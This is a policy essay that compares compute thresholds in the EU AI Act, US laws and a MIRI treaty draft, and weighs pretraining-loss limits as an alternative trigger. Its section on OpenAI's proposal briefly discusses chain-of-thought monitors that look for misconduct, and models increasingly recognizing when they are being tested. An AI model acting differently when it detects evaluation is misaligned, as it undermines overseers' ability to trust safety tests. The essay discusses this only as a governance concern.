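In this formula, N is the number of processors, L the time they run in seconds, H their peak speed and U the share of that speed they achieve on average. One of the Commission's worked examples is a language model trained for 370,000 processor-hours on Nvidia H100s, which have a peak speed of 989 trillion FLOP per second. If the processors averaged half that speed, the training used about 6.5 × 10^23 FLOP.

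The 30 percent margin does little harm in a screen. A company that estimates 9 × 10^24 FLOP in good faith may actually be using 1.17 × 10^25, and the main consequence is a late notice. A gate with the same margin would have to stop runs at a reported 7.7 × 10^24 FLOP to ensure that none passed 10^25.

Heim and Koessler disagree with the EU's decision to count post-training. They would count only pretraining, partly because the known scaling laws describe pretraining and partly because developers fine-tune the same model repeatedly. They also argue that including post-training makes little difference to the total, since fine-tuning usually added about 1 percent to pretraining compute, and about 14 percent in the largest ordinary case they knew of. But they also cite estimates that improvements after pretraining can be worth as much as a five- to twentyfold increase in training compute. If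 so, either way of counting can miss such an improvement when it uses little compute. The EU's broader count does better when the improvement uses a lot of compute, as with long RL runs. Heim and Koessler's percentages date from before developers relied so heavily on such runs.

When one company modifies another's model, the Commission normally treats it as the provider of a new model only if the modification uses more than a third of the original's training compute. For Llama 3.1 405B, a third is about 1.3 × 10^25 FLOP. A company could therefore retrain it with 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP without meeting this test, even though a model of its own trained with that much compute would be over the systemic-risk threshold. If the modifier cannot find out or estimate the original figure, the limit for a systemic-risk model falls to a third of 10^25, or 3.3 × 10^24. The Commission acknowledges that few modifications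 currently meet its test and may revise it. If the original developer modifies the model, all the compute it adds counts toward the same model's total.

### Whether the Commission can stop a run

European duties apply during training. The Commission considers that a model's life begins with the main pretraining run and that its developer must continuously assess and reduce systemic risks from then on.

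Since August 2, 2026, the European Commission has been able to demand information, evaluate models and fine companies up to 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. According to its *Article 93* page, it can ask a company to comply with its documentation duties, to reduce a risk after an evaluation has raised serious concern, or to restrict, withdraw or recall a model from the market. The page does not list stopping or pausing training among these measures.

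A lawyer could argue that a request to reduce a risk might include a pause, since Article 55 covers risks that stem from development. Nothing in the wording rules this out. But the Commission would first have to evaluate the unfinished model and find a serious risk at the level of the whole Union, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. If a company in formal talks offers commitments to reduce a systemic risk, the Commission can also make them binding, so it could in principle hold the company to a pause that the company had proposed.

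The threat of fines and exclusion from the EU market might partly substitute for a power to stop training. A company with a turnover of €20 billion could face a fine of €600 million, which is more than many training runs cost. But the threat works only on companies that want to do business in the EU and expect the Commission to act.

The Act also does little about models that stay inside a company. Its definition of a general-purpose model leaves out models used for research, development or prototyping before they go on the market. Huijts, in *Pacing Frontier AI Models*, argues that internal research models and tests before release are therefore generally outside the Act, and that incidents in controlled test environments may escape it. The break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026 began in a test. The Commission's guidelines narrow this gap slightly by treating a model as on the market if a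 company uses it internally for something essential to a product it provides to others, or in a way that affects people's rights in the EU. The exclusion is compatible with duties that start at pretraining if those duties apply to models that a company later sells. A developer's duties are less certain if it has not decided whether to sell the model.

Enforcement also moves slowly compared with training. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* describes the first formal requests for information, which the Commission's AI Office sent on August 29, 2026. Some concerned safety, security and independent evaluations, and others went to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data. A company has a set deadline to reply, and if the reply is inadequate, the AI Office can evaluate the model itself. The Commission can ask the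 company to reduce a risk only if that evaluation finds the risk is serious. The AI Office prefers to begin with informal technical talks, according to the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*. A training run like Meta's, which took about 67 days, could finish before this process did.

### Thresholds in the United States

American lawmakers have mostly used a threshold of 10^26 operations, ten times the European figure. President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 was the first compute threshold to take effect anywhere, according to *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance*. Companies had to tell the federal government if they were developing or planned to develop a model above 10^26 operations. They also had to report how they protected the model's parameters and share the results of red-teaming. The order did not require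 them to get approval before training. President Trump revoked it on returning to office in 2025.

California's Senate Bill 1047, which State Senator Scott Wiener introduced in February 2024, came closer to regulating training itself. It covered models that took more than 10^26 operations and cost over $100 million to train. Before starting such a run, a developer would have needed a written safety protocol and the ability to shut everything down promptly, including the training, but the developer would have controlled the shutdown. The bill also treated a covered model as a new one if someone fine-tuned it with more than 3 × 10^25 operations. This was a fixed threshold, whereas the EU uses a fraction. The legislature passed the bill, but the governor vetoed it.

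California then enacted a milder law, Senate Bill 53, which took effect in January 2026. It keeps the 10^26 threshold and counts later fine-tuning and RL toward it. Developers of models above the threshold must publish a report on each new model by its release and report critical safety incidents to the state. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and send the state summaries of their assessments of risks from internal use. As signed, the law lets the attorney general seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation but gives no official the power to halt training. New York's RAISE Act, due to take effect in January 2027, combines the same compute and revenue figures and gives developers 72 hours to report a safety incident.

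A revenue test makes sense for a law about paperwork, because it spares companies that cannot afford compliance staff. It would work poorly as a gate on training, because low revenue doesn't make a developer's model safer. A start-up with billions of dollars from investors and few customers could train a very large model while earning less than $500 million.

Compute may also matter in American courts even if no statute sets a threshold. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* suggests that when someone sues a developer, judges could treat the amount of training compute as one sign of whether the harm was foreseeable. A company that had trained at an unprecedented scale might then find it harder to claim that it could not have expected new dangers. Such lawsuits would normally come after the harm, so they could deter a reckless training run but would seldom interrupt one.

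### A treaty in which the number is the stop

In 2025, researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a California nonprofit that warns of human extinction from AI, published a draft international agreement. Under it, a coalition led by the United States and China would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP and monitor those between 10^22 and 10^24. The ban would last until development could go ahead safely. Any run above the limit would violate the agreement, so nobody would have to prove that a particular model was dangerous.

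This removes the delay between a warning and a decision, but the cap lies far below the compute used to train models that companies have already released without catastrophe, so it would stop many harmless runs along with any dangerous one. Heim and Koessler would not rely on such a crude measure alone. The MIRI researchers accept its crudeness because they think the possible harm is extreme and irreversible. They would also restrict research toward superintelligence, because better algorithms could otherwise let developers train increasingly capable models under the cap. Inspectors would enforce the limits by tracking AI chips and checking how their owners use them, which requires governments to know where most of those chips are.

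The rules compare as follows:

| Rule | Number | When it applies | What follows | Power to stop a run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10^25 FLOP | When the developer knows the run will cross it, usually before pretraining | Notification, evaluation, risk reduction, incident reports, security | None stated; the Commission can fine, or restrict or recall the model |
| Executive Order 14110 (revoked) | 10^26 operations | Planning and training | Notification, security reports, red-teaming results | None |
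| California SB 1047 (vetoed) | 10^26 operations and over $100 million in cost | Before training | Safety protocol and ability to shut down | Developer had to be able to stop |
| California SB 53 | 10^26 operations; further duties above $500 million in revenue | Mainly at release, with some duties for internal use | Published framework and reports, incident reports | None in the law as signed |
| New York RAISE Act (from January 2027) | 10^26 operations and over $500 million in revenue | Mainly at release | Published safety framework, incident reports within 72 hours | None aimed at training |
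| MIRI draft agreement (proposal) | 10^24 FLOP | Before and during training | Ban above the number, monitoring from 10^22 | Yes, the number is the limit |

The thresholds are far apart, as the training of Llama 3.1 405B illustrates. It used 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, which is 3.8 times the European threshold, 38 times the cap in MIRI's draft agreement and 38% of the American threshold. At the speed of Meta's processors, the run would have entered the draft agreement's monitored range after about 25 minutes and reached the cap after 42 hours. It would have passed the European threshold on about day 18 and taken almost six months to reach the American threshold of 10^26 FLOP.

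Meta released the model in 2024, before the European duties began. Companies have until August 2, 2027, to bring models that were already on the EU market into compliance. Publishing the parameters does not exempt a company, because the Act's open-source exemptions do not cover models with systemic risk. A developer starting a new run of the same size would have to notify the Commission at about the time training began, and could then finish the run.

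## How well training compute tracks capability

Legislators who write a compute threshold into law assume that a model trained with more operations can do more. That holds fairly well when one company trains its models in the same way at about the same time. In *Pre-training isn't dead, it’s just resting*, tmychow measured how benchmark scores rose with pretraining compute across eight text-only Llama 3 models with 1 billion to 405 billion parameters. Meta released them within eight months in 2024, so its methods had little time to change. tmychow then applied the trend to OpenAI's GPT-4.5, which used about ten times as much pretraining compute as GPT-4. GPT-4.5 did at least as well as the trend predicted.

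The link between training compute and capability is much weaker across models from different companies and years, all of which a law has to cover. In 2025, OpenAI's best model probably took less compute to train than the weaker one before it. In 2026, Anthropic reached the frontier with training runs below the threshold in California's law.

### Better algorithms

Developers keep finding ways to get the same result from fewer operations, for instance with cleaner data, a more efficient architecture or better-chosen settings. Anthropic expresses these gains as compute multipliers. According to Infobae, Anthropic co-founder Tom Brown explained in a video for investors that a multiplier of 4 means training the same model with a quarter of the compute, and that multipliers compound. Two improvements worth 2 and 1.5 would together cut the compute to a third.

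If methods improve by a factor g each year, the compute needed for a fixed ability after t years is:

C(t) = C(0) / g^t

Estimates of g include about 3 and about 6, with wide uncertainty around both. For an ability that takes 10^26 FLOP today, they give:

| Years from now | FLOP needed at 3x a year | FLOP needed at 6x a year |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10^26 | 10^26 |
| 1 | 3.3 × 10^25 | 1.7 × 10^25 |
| 2 | 1.1 × 10^25 | 2.8 × 10^24 |
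| 3 | 3.7 × 10^24 | 4.6 × 10^23 |

If the compute needed for a given ability falls by a factor of 3 each year, it halves about every eight months. If it falls by a factor of 6, it halves in less than five. Even on the slower estimate, a limit of 5 × 10^25 for an ability that now appears at 10^26 would lose its safety margin in about eight months.

President Biden's order set the American threshold at 10^26 operations in October 2023. If the compute needed to reach a given capability falls by a factor of 3 each year, matching a model that took 10^26 operations then would take about 3.3 × 10^24 by December 2026. If it falls by a factor of 6 each year, the figure would be about 4 × 10^23. Both are below the European threshold of 10^25.

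These rates are averages over past years and broad measures of performance, so the compute needed for a particular dangerous ability could fall faster or more slowly. The rates may also be out of date. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports that METR reviewed Anthropic's internal data and interviewed its staff in 2026, and concluded that the company was developing its systems about twice as quickly as a year before. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, a post by thezvi, gives METR's range as 1.3 to 3 times the earlier pace and adds that METR thought AI systems doing research probably caused most of the speed-up. METR was measuring capability, which also grows when companies use more compute, so its result does not translate directly into g. But if efficiency gains had sped up to the same degree, 3x a year would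 have become 9x, and a capability that took 10^26 FLOP would take about 1.2 × 10^24 two years later.

A chart from Anthropic's presentation to investors seems to show the trend, but its vertical axis has no numbers, so nobody can read a rate from it. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, drew attention to the chart in November. It plots a "pretraining compute multiplier" for code from July 2024 to October 2026. The vertical axis is logarithmic, so a steady yearly gain would appear as a straight line, and Coxon took the curve to mean that the gains are speeding up. A footnote describes the points as internal approximations for illustration only. Omar Khattab of MIT said the footnote left the chart without any content, while Thariq, who worked at Anthropic until October, considered it ordinary legal wording and thought people should take the chart seriously.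 According to Infobae, Anthropic did not comment on the image, and the website ORIENS noted that nobody had independently confirmed its origin.

The share offering also mentions that "compute efficiency", meaning revenue per unit of compute, rose more than fourfold between early 2025 and the third quarter of 2026. Because it measures revenue, this rise is not evidence about training, even though its rate of about 2.5x a year is close to the 3x estimate.

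### Frontier models below 10^26 FLOP

Better evidence came in December 2026, when Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied to Pachocki's proposal for limits based on loss. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) weighs loss as a way to pace AI development. Kaplan also disclosed that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026 took less than 10^26 FLOP to train, and many took far less, as IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议* reports. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) adds that Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, said the same and that this included models that had advanced the frontier. Kaplan and McCandlish led the 2020 scaling-law paper behind the 6 × N × D formula.

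Kaplan attributes most of the growth in capability to fast algorithmic progress. He thinks a developer could in future stay at the frontier without any single training run above 10^26 FLOP, even if nothing limited the pace of its internal research. He still regards compute as perhaps the most important resource in AI research, because experiments, synthetic data and RL all use it.

The disclosure is limited evidence because it comes from the company itself, covers only released models, and allows for exceptions with the word "most". Outsiders had guessed much higher for at least one model. *My picture of the present in AI*, a page on the forum LessWrong, includes an estimate of about 10^27 FLOP for Mythos, the model with which Anthropic made a large advance in spring 2026. The estimate assumes that about 300,000 of Amazon's Trainium 2 chips ran for three months at 40 percent of their peak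 speed, which gives 1.3 × 10^27. Mythos may be one of the exceptions, or the estimate may be more than ten times too high. Someone with the data center's records could find out which, but an outsider couldn't tell from using the model.

Anthropic had corrected such guesses before. It told a writer, whose note Willison (2025) reposted, that Claude 3.7 Sonnet was not a 10^26 FLOP model and had cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train. It added that future models would be much bigger. Even if they were, most of the ones released in 2026 stayed under 10^26 FLOP.

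Laws with a threshold of 10^26 operations, such as California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, can therefore miss some of the most capable models. A model trained with 6 × 10^25 operations, including its RL, would fall outside the duties that depend on its own compute, however capable it was. A competitor that used 2 × 10^26 operations inefficiently would have to report on a weaker model. Anthropic could still have company-wide duties if it had trained even one model above the threshold, but regulators would learn less about its models below it.

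A gate at 10^26 would not have stopped most of Anthropic's 2026 training runs. The European threshold still covers runs between 10^25 and 10^26. Since June 2026, Anthropic has called for a threshold of 10^25 for large developers, so the disclosure also supports a policy the company already favored.

### What reinforcement learning adds

When the EU drafted its AI Act, pretraining accounted for 90 to 99 percent of training compute, according to an article by the research organization Epoch AI and contributors to a Google DeepMind policy newsletter. Reinforcement learning (RL) has since become a much larger source of ability. The article compares OpenAI's GPT-4o with o1, which OpenAI trained further to reason through problems. Scores rose from 48 to 77 percent on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, and from 50 to 95 percent on the hardest level of MATH, a mathematics benchmark.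 Epoch AI thinks the extra training probably took less than a tenth of GPT-4o's pretraining compute.

Using that extra 10 percent of compute for more pretraining would have lowered the loss by only about half a percent, based on the exponent of 0.05 from the 2020 scaling-law paper.

OpenAI has not published o1's training compute, and Epoch AI can only guess that GPT-4o was its starting point. The version of o1 in the comparison also reasons at length before it answers, so some of the gain comes from compute used while answering. R1-Zero, from the Chinese company DeepSeek, is a clearer case because the scores come from the same model at different stages of RL. It began at 10 percent on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, and reached 71 percent after 8,000 steps. RL used about a fifth as much compute as the base model's pretraining. Adding that proportion to a pretraining run of 8 × 10^25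 FLOP would bring the total to 9.6 × 10^25, still below the American threshold.

The timing of recent progress fits this account. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* shows that the best score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one number per model, has grown about 90 percent faster since April 2024 than before, roughly when companies began to concentrate on RL and reasoning models. This timing does not prove that RL caused the acceleration, but growth in pretraining compute does not obviously explain it.

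GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, is a well-known example of a better model that came from a smaller training run. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5 but GPT-6 probably won't* estimates that GPT-5's final training run used less compute than that of GPT-4.5, which OpenAI had released six months earlier. A threshold set at GPT-4.5's training compute would have let OpenAI train GPT-5 without stopping.

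OpenAI had practical reasons to train a smaller model. Each earlier GPT model had used roughly 100 times as much compute as the one before, and another such step would have taken 10^27 FLOP, according to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*. Josh You of Epoch AI told the publication that this would have tied up around half of OpenAI's processors for three months, when the company also needed them for customers and experiments. Reinforcement learning looked likely to produce comparable gains with much less compute. xAI instead pretrained Grok 4 on more data than had been used for any earlier model, but evaluators did not find it markedly better than GPT-5 or Claude Opus 4.

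Defenders of compute thresholds can reply that RL uses little compute only while companies do little of it. By Epoch AI's estimate, compute for reasoning training grew about tenfold every three to five months, while pretraining compute grew four- to fivefold a year. At that pace, RL that starts at 10 percent of pretraining compute catches up within about half a year. The European and Californian rules both count RL compute, so heavy use of RL moves a model toward their thresholds. Epoch AI's researchers thought that RL compute could not keep growing this fast for much more than a year, after which larger pretraining runs might become attractive again.

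The reply is right about the count, but two models trained with 5 × 10^25 FLOP can have very different abilities if RL used 2 percent of that compute in one and 40 percent in the other. More than a year after GPT-5, most Claude models were still below the American threshold of 10^26 FLOP, so growth in RL had not by itself pushed the frontier past it.

### Compute spent outside the training run

A developer can also improve a model with compute that a law attributes to a different model or does not count. Distillation, in which a small model learns from a larger one, can take very little compute for the small model. According to Epoch AI, an early example, DistilBERT, kept 97 percent of the capabilities of its parent, BERT, with 40 percent fewer parameters and 3 percent of the compute. Meta used distillation for the small and mid-sized models of its Llama 4 family.

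Some parent models are never released to the public. In 2024 the analysis firm SemiAnalysis reported that Anthropic had finished training Claude 3.5 Opus, had not released it, and was using it to write training data for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and to score Sonnet's answers. Understanding AI's *It's the end of pretraining as we know it* explains why a company that can transfer most of a large model's ability to a smaller one has little reason to sell the large one. Claude 3 Opus cost $75 per million tokens of output, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet cost $15. Under the EU's counting rules, Sonnet's total would not include the compute used to train Opus.

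A developer can train on the outputs of a parent model it doesn't own. Dwarkesh Patel estimates in *What I learned this week* that a trillion tokens from Claude Opus 4.6 would cost $25 million, though he does not know whether that would be enough. Companies can hide a model's written reasoning from customers to make copying harder, but Patel expects determined copiers to get around this.

Distillation weakens a screen more than it weakens a gate that everyone obeys. Under a screen, developers can keep training large models and then distill their abilities into small models that escape notice. If a gate stopped every run at 10^25 FLOP, nobody could train a new model above that level. Developers could still distill the large models that already exist, including those with downloadable parameters, but they would have no stronger models to distill later.

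Models also use compute after training, when people run them, so decisions about training come too early to control it. *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025), by the philosopher Toby Ord, argues that a model trained below a threshold could match one above it if its user lets it reason for longer or try more often. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) gives examples such as sampling many answers and keeping the best, or letting the model look things up. Software tools help too. In Epoch AI's comparison, the same trained model, OpenAI's o3, did significantly better with tools than without them.

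Ord also writes that performance tends to level off as a model uses more compute at inference, and that researchers need time to get past such plateaus. A model at GPT-4's level with 100,000 times the usual inference compute might waste most of it. A regulator could try to count inference compute toward the threshold, but the total would then depend on how each customer used the model. Ord suggests that regulators might be able to save compute thresholds by keeping one at 10^26 FLOP of pretraining and adding a lower one for some other systems.

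A gate on training could allow for later improvements by stopping training earlier. Given the five- to twentyfold gains after pretraining that Heim and Koessler cite, the limit for an ability that would otherwise take 10^26 FLOP would have to be between 5 × 10^24 and 2 × 10^25 FLOP. Allowing for better algorithms would lower the limit further.

### Hooker's critique and the defense of compute as a filter

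Sara Hooker, who then headed the research lab of the AI company Cohere, raised many of these objections early, in *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024). She asked whether bigger models are always better and whether risk changes at a particular amount of compute, and concluded that the relationship between compute and risk is "highly uncertain and rapidly changing". She called the thresholds of the time "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk", and argued that lawmakers overestimated how well anyone can predict which abilities appear at which scale.

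Hooker also objected that no model in use in 2024 met the criteria in President Biden's order, which suggested to her that its drafters cared more about hypothetical future dangers than about the harms of existing models. That is a fair complaint about priorities, but it isn't a good objection to a threshold, which has to be set above existing models to stop dangerous training in time. Her point about prediction is stronger, since no developer has yet shown that it can forecast a new dangerous ability.

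Hooker's recommendations were less drastic than her verdict. Cohere's *The Limits of Thresholds*, a guide for policymakers based on her essay, suggests thresholds that change over time, clearer rules for counting FLOP, and other measures to use alongside compute or instead of it. Cohere sells AI models and so has an interest in how governments regulate them, but events in 2025 and 2026 bear out much of what Hooker wrote.

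Supporters of compute thresholds mostly accept that the measure is crude and defend it as a filter. Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril* proposes testing every model above a compute threshold for dangerous capabilities and restricting only those that fail. Without a threshold, regulators would have to demand expensive tests of every new model, which large companies could afford but start-ups could not. The 2024 article relied on the fact that the leading language models had consistently been those trained with the most compute. It mentioned o1 as a reason for doubt and suggested also covering models that match the capabilities of those above the threshold.

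Compute still separates the frontier from the bulk of AI models at any given date. Nobody has trained a leading general-purpose model with as little as 10^22 FLOP, and a regulator who tested only models above 10^25 would skip a very large number of harmless ones. Among the top few dozen models, however, compute no longer ranks them reliably. It may still be good enough as a filter, provided the threshold is low. If the filter misses a dangerous model, officials may still find it through incident reports or other criteria.

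If a compute threshold is used to stop training runs, compute has to rank models near the threshold correctly by capability. A threshold set at GPT-4.5's compute would have stopped any weaker model trained with more compute but allowed GPT-5. Koessler and colleagues conclude that compute should not determine when a risky activity may go ahead. Most people who defend compute thresholds therefore defend them only as a way to screen for models that need closer scrutiny.

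*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) proposes compute thresholds at which training must pause, because tests of dangerous capabilities cannot cover failures that nobody has thought of. This is a serious argument, since a cap on compute limits unknown abilities as well as known ones. But the protection weakens as algorithms improve. The paper acknowledges this and recommends that regulators be able to revise the thresholds quickly.

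### What it would take to keep lowering the limit

A fixed cap on training compute would slow AI progress without stopping it, because algorithms would keep improving. Pretraining compute has been growing four- to fivefold a year. If algorithms improve threefold a year, effective compute grows 12- to 15-fold. Freezing every developer's largest training run at today's size would leave only the threefold growth from algorithms. Scaling laws relate loss to the logarithm of compute, and on that scale about 40 to 45 percent of the yearly progress would continue. If algorithms improved sixfold a year, 53 to 56 percent would continue. *My picture of the present in AI* guesses that algorithms account for perhaps 60 or 80 percent of all AI progress, in which case a freeze would slow progress even less.

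Freezing the final runs might slow research on algorithms a little, since developers like to test ideas at full scale. But most of OpenAI's compute in 2024 went to experiments, according to media reports cited in Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025*. A cap on individual runs would still allow smaller experiments. OpenAI's spending on research compute was expected to rise from about $5 billion in 2024 to $9 billion in 2025, while the compute for its leading model's final run fell. A company's total research compute may therefore be a better sign that it is at the frontier than the size of any one run, though it would be less useful for deciding when to stop a particular run.

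To hold capability at a fixed level, a regulator would have to keep lowering the compute limit. If the compute needed to reach that level falls 3x a year, a limit of 10^26 FLOP would have to drop to 10^25 in about two years and to 10^24 in just over four. At 6x a year, it would have to reach 10^24 in about two and a half years. The regulator would also have to choose between these estimates. After two years they differ by a factor of four, so a limit based on the slower one could be four times too high.

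Lowering the limit subjects more developers to it. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) projected that by the end of 2028 there would be 165 models above 10^25 FLOP and 81 above 10^26, with more models added each year than the year before. By that projection, lowering an American screen from 10^26 to 10^25 would roughly double the number of models it covers, which a regulator could probably manage. Lowering a gate from 10^25 to 10^24 would forbid runs that had been legal two years earlier, many of them by companies far from the frontier.

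Small runs are also easier to hide. A cluster of 1,000 processors, each running at the speed Meta achieved, could carry out 10^24 FLOP in about a month. By contrast, an inspector looking for runs of 10^26 FLOP has to watch only a few very large data centers. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) predicts that better hardware and software will weaken many forms of compute governance, because a given level of ability will require less and less hardware.

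### Effective compute

A law could avoid constant revision by stating its threshold in effective compute, which adjusts for the method:

effective compute = C × M

Effective compute is training compute multiplied by the number of times more compute an agreed older method would need to get the same result. If methods improve 3x a year for two years, that multiplier is 9, and a run of 2 × 10^25 FLOP has an effective compute of 1.8 × 10^26. This run would exceed a threshold of 10^26 in effective compute, but not the same threshold in plain FLOP. Heim and Koessler consider effective compute a highly promising metric, but much harder to measure than plain FLOP.

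An outsider can check C from the hardware, but can't determine M that way. Suppose two companies each rent the same processors for the same two months and use 4 × 10^25 FLOP. The first has an M of 2, so its effective compute is 8 × 10^25. The second has an M of 8, so its effective compute is 3.2 × 10^26. Only the second has crossed an effective-compute threshold of 10^26, even though the data center's records for the two are identical.

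To find M, someone has to train models with both the old and new methods and compare how much compute each needs for the same result. Nobody is likely to spend hundreds of millions of dollars training an obsolete model at full scale for the comparison, so researchers have to extrapolate M from smaller runs. M also depends on which result they choose. It might be 8 for computer code and 3 for ordinary prose, and Anthropic's investor chart covers only code. For RL, M may be undefined, because perhaps no amount of pretraining by the older method would have brought R1-Zero to 71 percent on AIME.

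The measurement also requires access to methods that companies keep secret. Anthropic let METR see much of its internal data in 2026 but redacted what was driving its faster progress, partly because competitors could have used the information to speed up too. A company approaching a limit would have another reason for secrecy, since a lower M leaves it more room to train. An auditor inside the company might overcome this, but the regulator would then depend on that access and lose the simple outside check that made compute attractive.

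Such an auditor could also measure the trained model's loss directly, without converting it into the compute an older method would have needed. A METR employee who posts as Tenobrus, speaking personally and quoted by thezvi, was unsure that loss was exactly the right measure for pacing AI development. Tenobrus still thought it much better than compute alone, because much of the recent acceleration seemed to come from efficiency.

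## Pretraining loss as an alternative trigger

Loss has one clear advantage over compute as a trigger: it reflects how good a developer's methods are. Suppose two companies each use 4 × 10^25 FLOP for pretraining, but one has methods four times as efficient. A compute limit would treat the two runs alike. Under the scaling law that Kaplan's group fitted in 2020, the more efficient company's model would have a loss about 7 percent lower. If the other model reached 0.80, this one would reach about 0.75, and a rule against going below 0.78 would stop only the better model. Such a rule would also apply to models trained with less than 10^26 FLOP, as most of Anthropic's 2026 models were, and a regulator would not have to tighten it every year to keep up with better algorithms.

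This matters to Jakub Pachocki, whose essay OpenAI published in November 2026, because he expects AI systems to start finding better ways to pretrain models. OpenAI's models had recently resolved a series of open problems in mathematics, and he thinks a similar "avalanche" of pretraining advances could conceivably come as soon as 2027. Loss would reflect those advances whether people or machines made them. Pachocki attributes most of OpenAI's fast progress in 2026 to long-term research and investment in compute, and a smaller part to automation, although AI had already helped design the newest models.

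### Pachocki's proposal

Pachocki describes pretraining as the training of a compressor. A program that predicts text well can also store it in little space, by giving shorter codes to tokens it predicts with higher probability. A token with a predicted probability of one half takes one bit, and one with a probability of one eighth takes three. The average loss is therefore the size of the compressed text per token. Pachocki thinks that new abilities come mainly from better compression, and that developers then draw them out with prompts, fine-tuning and RL.

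According to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit*, the test text is a fixed snapshot of OpenAI's own code, which the company keeps out of the training data. Pachocki pairs levels of loss on this text with abilities:

| Loss | Typical probability given to the right token | Ability |
|---|---|---|
| About 0.99 (GPT-3.5) | 37% | Fluent conversation |
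| About 0.91 (GPT-4) | 40% | Productive step-by-step reasoning |
| Below 0.80 | Above 45% | "Transformative" abilities in cybersecurity and mathematics |
| About 0.76 | 47% | Groundbreaking results on open problems in mathematics |
| 0.68 to 0.70 (expected) | 50–51% | Further transformative abilities, which he cannot name |

The middle column gives e^(−loss), which is the geometric average of the probabilities that the model assigned to the actual next tokens, assuming OpenAI uses natural logarithms. This average rose by only ten percentage points between the model behind the first ChatGPT and the one that produced new mathematics.

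Pachocki proposes that developers agree on a common limit, based on loss and other measurements, and not cross it until they reach a concrete milestone in understanding and monitoring AI behavior. His example is a successor to chain-of-thought monitors, which look for signs of misconduct in the reasoning a model writes before it answers. Further limits would follow. He also wants developers to agree on how to evaluate models in the 0.68–0.70 range by the time anyone first uses one.

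Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's chief executive and president, took up the idea on November 30. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* calls perplexity "our closest approximation of model IQ" and recommends using it alongside other evaluations. To go past the first limit, a developer would mainly have to show that people could still monitor its models. Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas* points out that Altman and Brockman did not say where that limit should be, who would check that companies kept to it, or what would happen to those that didn't.

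### Choosing a limit without knowing what lies beyond it

Pachocki writes that it was "not at all clear a priori" that these abilities would appear at these levels of loss. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI whom thezvi quotes, said that nobody on Earth had predicted which abilities would appear at which levels. OpenAI learned which ability appeared at each level by training a model to that level. The range of 0.68 to 0.70 is an extrapolation from a few earlier levels, and a dangerous ability could just as well appear at 0.74. Nobody can calculate a safety margin from these figures, because nobody knows the loss at which the danger begins.

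Developers could still limit how far each new model goes beyond the last one they examined closely. Pachocki's monitoring milestone suits this kind of rule because developers would only have to show that they could tell if a model misused a new ability, and nobody would have to predict which ability comes next. A first limit at 0.68 would protect much less, since companies could go from 0.76 to 0.68, the range where Pachocki expects surprises, without new monitoring. He also expects models to get better at recognizing when someone is testing them, which would make each examination less reliable than the last.

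Companies may not have long to develop better monitoring. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), a METR analysis, fits two straight lines to OpenAI's published losses by model release date. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, seven times as fast. At the newer rate, loss would fall from 0.76 to the 0.68–0.70 range in about five or six months, compared with around three years at the older rate. The newer rate is based on less than a year of releases, so it may not last.

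Equal reductions in loss also may not bring equal gains in ability, partly because nobody knows how low the loss can go. If the floor is 0.50, a model that improves from 0.80 to 0.70 has removed a third of the loss it could still remove. If the floor is 0.60, it has removed half. Pachocki expects that near the floor, smaller reductions in loss will bring larger gains in intelligence. Successive loss limits would then have to be set closer and closer together.

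Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, are not very worried about where to set the first limit, because they want to slow AI progress right away. They consider a version in which nobody trains a model with a lower loss than any existing model for at least the next few months. They argue that the control of AI models, the security of AI companies and society's preparations are already inadequate, so developers needn't wait for a particular loss before stopping. This is a coherent reason to stop now, but it is based on a judgment about risk rather than on the loss figures.

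### Why a loss limit would have stopped GPT-4.5 before o3

Kaplan answered Pachocki on December 4 and published Anthropic's loss curve in return. He calls loss an excellent research tool, since developers can use it to forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. But he does not think it is enough for a limit. He compared loss with a capability score that Anthropic calculates from many benchmarks, and IT之家 gives his figures for four OpenAI models:

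| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | About 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | About 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

If the companies had agreed not to go below a loss of 0.89, OpenAI could have trained GPT-4o, o1 and o3 but not GPT-4.5, even though o3 scores 12 points higher than GPT-4.5. A limit of 0.903 would have stopped both o3 and GPT-4.5 but still allowed o1. No limit on loss could have stopped o3 and allowed GPT-4.5.

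OpenAI made o1 and o3 much more capable with RL, which leaves the pretraining loss unchanged. GPT-4o and o1 have matching losses, which fits Epoch AI's guess that OpenAI built one from the other. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 3.6 Sonnet and 3.7 Sonnet also had almost the same loss, but they scored 130, 133 and 140.

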